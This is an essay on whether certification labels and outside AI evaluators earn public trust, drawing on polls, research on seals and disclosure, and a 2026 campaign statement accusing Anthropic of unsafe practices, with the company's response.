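A certification label takes readers even less effort than an explanation. Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. A label raised people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially where the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about privacy but were less sure that labels could settle doubts about a system's performance.

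This result is encouraging for auditors, but the participants were judging scenarios, and a label awarded after a careless audit might have raised their trust just as much. A better experiment would give people both safe and unsafe systems and measure whether labels helped them tell the two apart. It would also vary who had checked the systems (the developer, a charity, a commercial auditor or the state).

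The closest evidence on whether it matters who does the checking comes from environmental labels. Nicole Darnall, Hyunjung Ji and Diego Vázquez-Brust (2018) surveyed more than 1,200 consumers for *Third-Party Certification, Sponsorship, and Consumers' Ecolabel Use*. People who trusted government or environmental groups were more likely to use labels sponsored by them, and did not distinguish between independently certified and uncertified labels. Outside certification seemed to help mainly when people distrusted the sponsor, as many distrusted business associations.

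If AI labels work the same way, a respected charity's name would raise trust whether or not its checks were thorough. The survey recorded existing attitudes and did not assign sponsors at random, so it can't prove that the sponsor's identity caused the difference. Non-profits still have a reason to be careful about where their names appear.

### What polls have asked

Pollsters rarely ask about non-profit evaluators by name. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe came close in a survey of 2,000 adults, published as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). Pew Research Center has since asked about government and companies, and Gallup has asked who should test AI.

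| Poll of American adults | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, June 2018 | Confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public's best interests | 50% had at least a fair amount |
| Pew, August 2024 | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% had little or none |
| Pew, August 2024 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had little or none |
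| Pew, spring 2025 | Trust in the US to regulate AI effectively | 44% had some or a lot, 47% little or none |
| Gallup, April to May 2025 | Who should test AI systems for safety | 72% chose independent experts |

The two Pew questions about regulation covered nearly the same subject less than a year apart but got quite different results. Some opinions may have changed in between. The wording may also have mattered, because one question asked about "the government" and the other about the country, and people who dislike an administration may still have some faith in their country.

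Gallup's result comes closest to supporting outside evaluators, but "independent experts" is a flattering description of them. Respondents who chose this answer might not consider a charity independent if its donors hold shares in AI companies. They may have been thinking of university scientists or government laboratories.

In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey, respondents had slightly less confidence in "a non-profit AI research organization", with OpenAI as the example, than in university researchers. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary the following year, so anyone who had trusted it because it was a non-profit would have had to reconsider.

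All these polls predate the Hugging Face attack and the lawsuits that followed, so they are a poor guide to how Americans felt about AI companies by late 2026. O'Neill would also warn against treating the answers as a measure of trustworthiness. The 59% with little confidence in companies might be too suspicious of some and not suspicious enough of others.

### When a respected name reassures too much

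When a company truthfully says that an evaluator has examined its model, readers may imagine a much fuller examination than took place. METR had to correct people who mistook its early pilots for audits. The risk has grown as companies have begun naming several assessors at once, each with a narrow assignment.

Readers can greatly underestimate the risk of a serious problem if they don't know how much an evaluator examined. Suppose 20% of companies have a serious problem, and an evaluator finds 70% of the problems in the areas it examines. If it examines everything, a clean report lowers the probability of a serious problem to about 7%. If it examines only a quarter of the places where a problem could be, it will find 35 of the 200 problems in 1,000 companies. It will issue 965 clean reports, 165 of them for companies with a serious problem, so the probability of a serious problem after a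 clean report is about 17%. A reader who assumes the evaluator examined everything will still believe it is 7%.

Website privacy seals are a similar case. TRUSTe, originally a non-profit, sold seals to sites that met its privacy standards. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Honest sites had less need for a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too weak to exclude untrustworthy ones.

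In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had failed more than 1,000 times to carry out its promised yearly checks of websites it certified. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008 but let some clients keep calling it a non-profit. It agreed to pay $200,000 to settle. Visitors to those sites saw a familiar name but had no easy way to learn whether the checks had been done or that TRUSTe was no longer a non-profit.

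A clear statement of limits should help, and an experiment on false news suggests what it should contain. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) asked people which true and false headlines they would share. With no warnings, people would share about 30% of the false headlines. When the researchers put warnings on some of the false headlines, people would share only 16% of those, but 36% of the false headlines without a warning. Some participants apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, because an unmarked headline then looked unchecked.

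An evaluator could list what it did not examine beside what it did. Before starting its first assessment at OpenAI, for example, METR could state in one sentence that the assessment covers one training run and not the company's other models. If the contract let OpenAI use METR's name only alongside that sentence, people who never open the report would also learn of the limit.

Where the statement appears matters because few people read caveats. *Perceptions and Misperceptions Regarding the Unqualified Auditor's Report* (Glen Gray and colleagues, 2011) draws on discussions with users of company accounts. They valued the auditor's report but generally didn't read it, checking only whether the auditor had approved the accounts. Most readers would probably also skip a paragraph on page 40 of a system card.

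Even readers who see a warning may not allow for it enough. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When the volunteers didn't know this, these advisers suggested about $20 on average, and the guesses averaged about $17. When the volunteers did know, the averages rose to about $24 and $18. Disclosure made the volunteers more sceptical, but the advisers exaggerated more than enough to offset this, possibly because they felt they had given fair warning.

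Professional evaluators have reputations to protect, so they are unlikely to behave like advisers in a short game. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that process transparency alone can make up for a conflict of interest.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety helped publish *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused the company of misusing the public's trust. Its signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* in the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

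The signatories complain that Anthropic warns of the dangers of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, while trying to achieve it first. Other companies are trying to do the same, but the organisers singled out Anthropic because it presents itself as an AI safety company and, in their view, uses that reputation to win investors, staff and political influence.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the center's more specific charges. The center said Anthropic had described recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and, in February, had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. It also accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

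The charge about the pause is well founded, but Anthropic's main rivals had weakened similar commitments. The evidence on lobbying is more mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) examined a leaked draft bill from the company, a variation on the proposed Frontier Act. He found it stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't convinced it was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

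Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, signed the statement and made a broader argument in a post of 19 November (So8res, 2026, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). Leaders of AI companies often say that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their rivals. Soares was unsure whether this could justify building a technology that threatens everyone, but he was confident that anyone who does build it has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

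These critics all relied on public information. Anthropic's share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks" from AI, and the company told investors that its safeguards might prove inadequate. The signatories thought this candour made matters worse, because the company was going ahead with something it had called dangerous. Disclosure gave them better grounds for distrust, which O'Neill would count as a use of transparency rather than a failure of it.

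### Anthropic's answer

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson responding to the company's critics in general. The spokesperson said Anthropic had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to this vision.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised at the stock exchange on 19 November that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and that people could control them. He also promised that it would not give in to commercial or political pressure.

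The promise is hard to rely on because Anthropic would judge its own confidence. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) describes a partial safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint four of the company's seven directors. All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could do this together if they disagreed with the trustees about delaying a model. Employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares, so a long delay could cost them a great deal.

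On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came 12 days after the statement, but nothing connects the two, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. The pause is still better evidence of good faith than a speech, because delaying a product costs money. But it doesn't answer the signatories' main complaint, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to build the next one.

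### Campaigning and neutrality

The Center for AI Safety described its role in the statement differently in different places. In its announcement of 18 November, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said it had joined a coalition. Six days later, it said in its newsletter that it had led the effort. On the statement's website, the center appears only in the contact addresses and in the last signatory's entry, that of its executive director, Dan Hendrycks. xAI, a rival of Anthropic, named Hendrycks as an adviser when Elon Musk launched the company in 2023. A group that accuses a company of misleading branding should make its own role obvious, though none of this makes the charges false, and readers can check most of them in public documents.

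METR works very differently and avoided even comparing companies in its Frontier Risk Report. None of the signatories shown on the statement's website lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce or Redwood Research as an affiliation. These groups need the companies' permission for much of their work, so they may be holding back out of caution as well as a belief in neutrality.

Other organisations do both kinds of work. Steven Adler co-founded Guidelight, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, and told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". The Future of Life Institute grades the companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, and its chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, signed the statement, as did Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger, who had graded companies for the institute's index in 2025.

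Yet in July 2026 the index had ranked Anthropic first overall. *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, notes that the company also came first in five of the six areas. The two judgements are compatible, because the safest of nine companies may still not be safe. Mowshowitz had written in October that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". The July grades are some evidence that the institute's leaders don't let their campaigning decide the results.

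A badly graded company now has an easier reply, though. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download. The institute can answer that argument about method by defending its indicators. A complaint that its leaders campaign against the companies they grade is harder to answer, even if their views never affected a score. The index also includes contested value judgements. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers treated the industry's turn to military work as an emerging harm, though some readers would call that work a public service.

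### Does advocacy cost credibility?

There is no direct evidence that campaigning has made the public trust an AI safety group less. The closest experiments concern scientists and a scientific journal.

In *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017), John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans a post in which a fictional climate scientist either just reported a finding or called for action. Participants found the scientist about as credible when the post urged action on climate change, or limits on emissions from coal plants, as when it only reported the finding. Credibility fell only when the post called for more nuclear power stations. People may therefore object to a particular recommendation more than to advocacy itself.

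Taking sides in an election seems riskier. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Jiuyun Zhang studied 4,260 Americans and told some of them about the endorsement. Donald Trump's supporters who were told trusted the journal much less and were less likely to request its articles on vaccines. The endorsement did little to raise trust among Biden's supporters.

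The statement against Anthropic falls between these cases. It condemns one company by name but doesn't support a political party, and its signatories include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Having such varied signatories may keep the center from looking partisan. It also makes the statement less informative about what should happen next, since the signatories would disagree about whether the remedy is a slower industry or a more open one.

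For an evaluator, the more immediate risk of campaigning is probably losing access to companies' unreleased models. Silence can damage credibility too, because people who already suspect that an evaluator is too close to a company will take its restraint as confirmation. An evaluator can reduce both risks by stating its findings plainly, including the unflattering ones, and leaving others to campaign on them. Cotra, for example, used METR's November assessment to argue, in a personal capacity, that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy.
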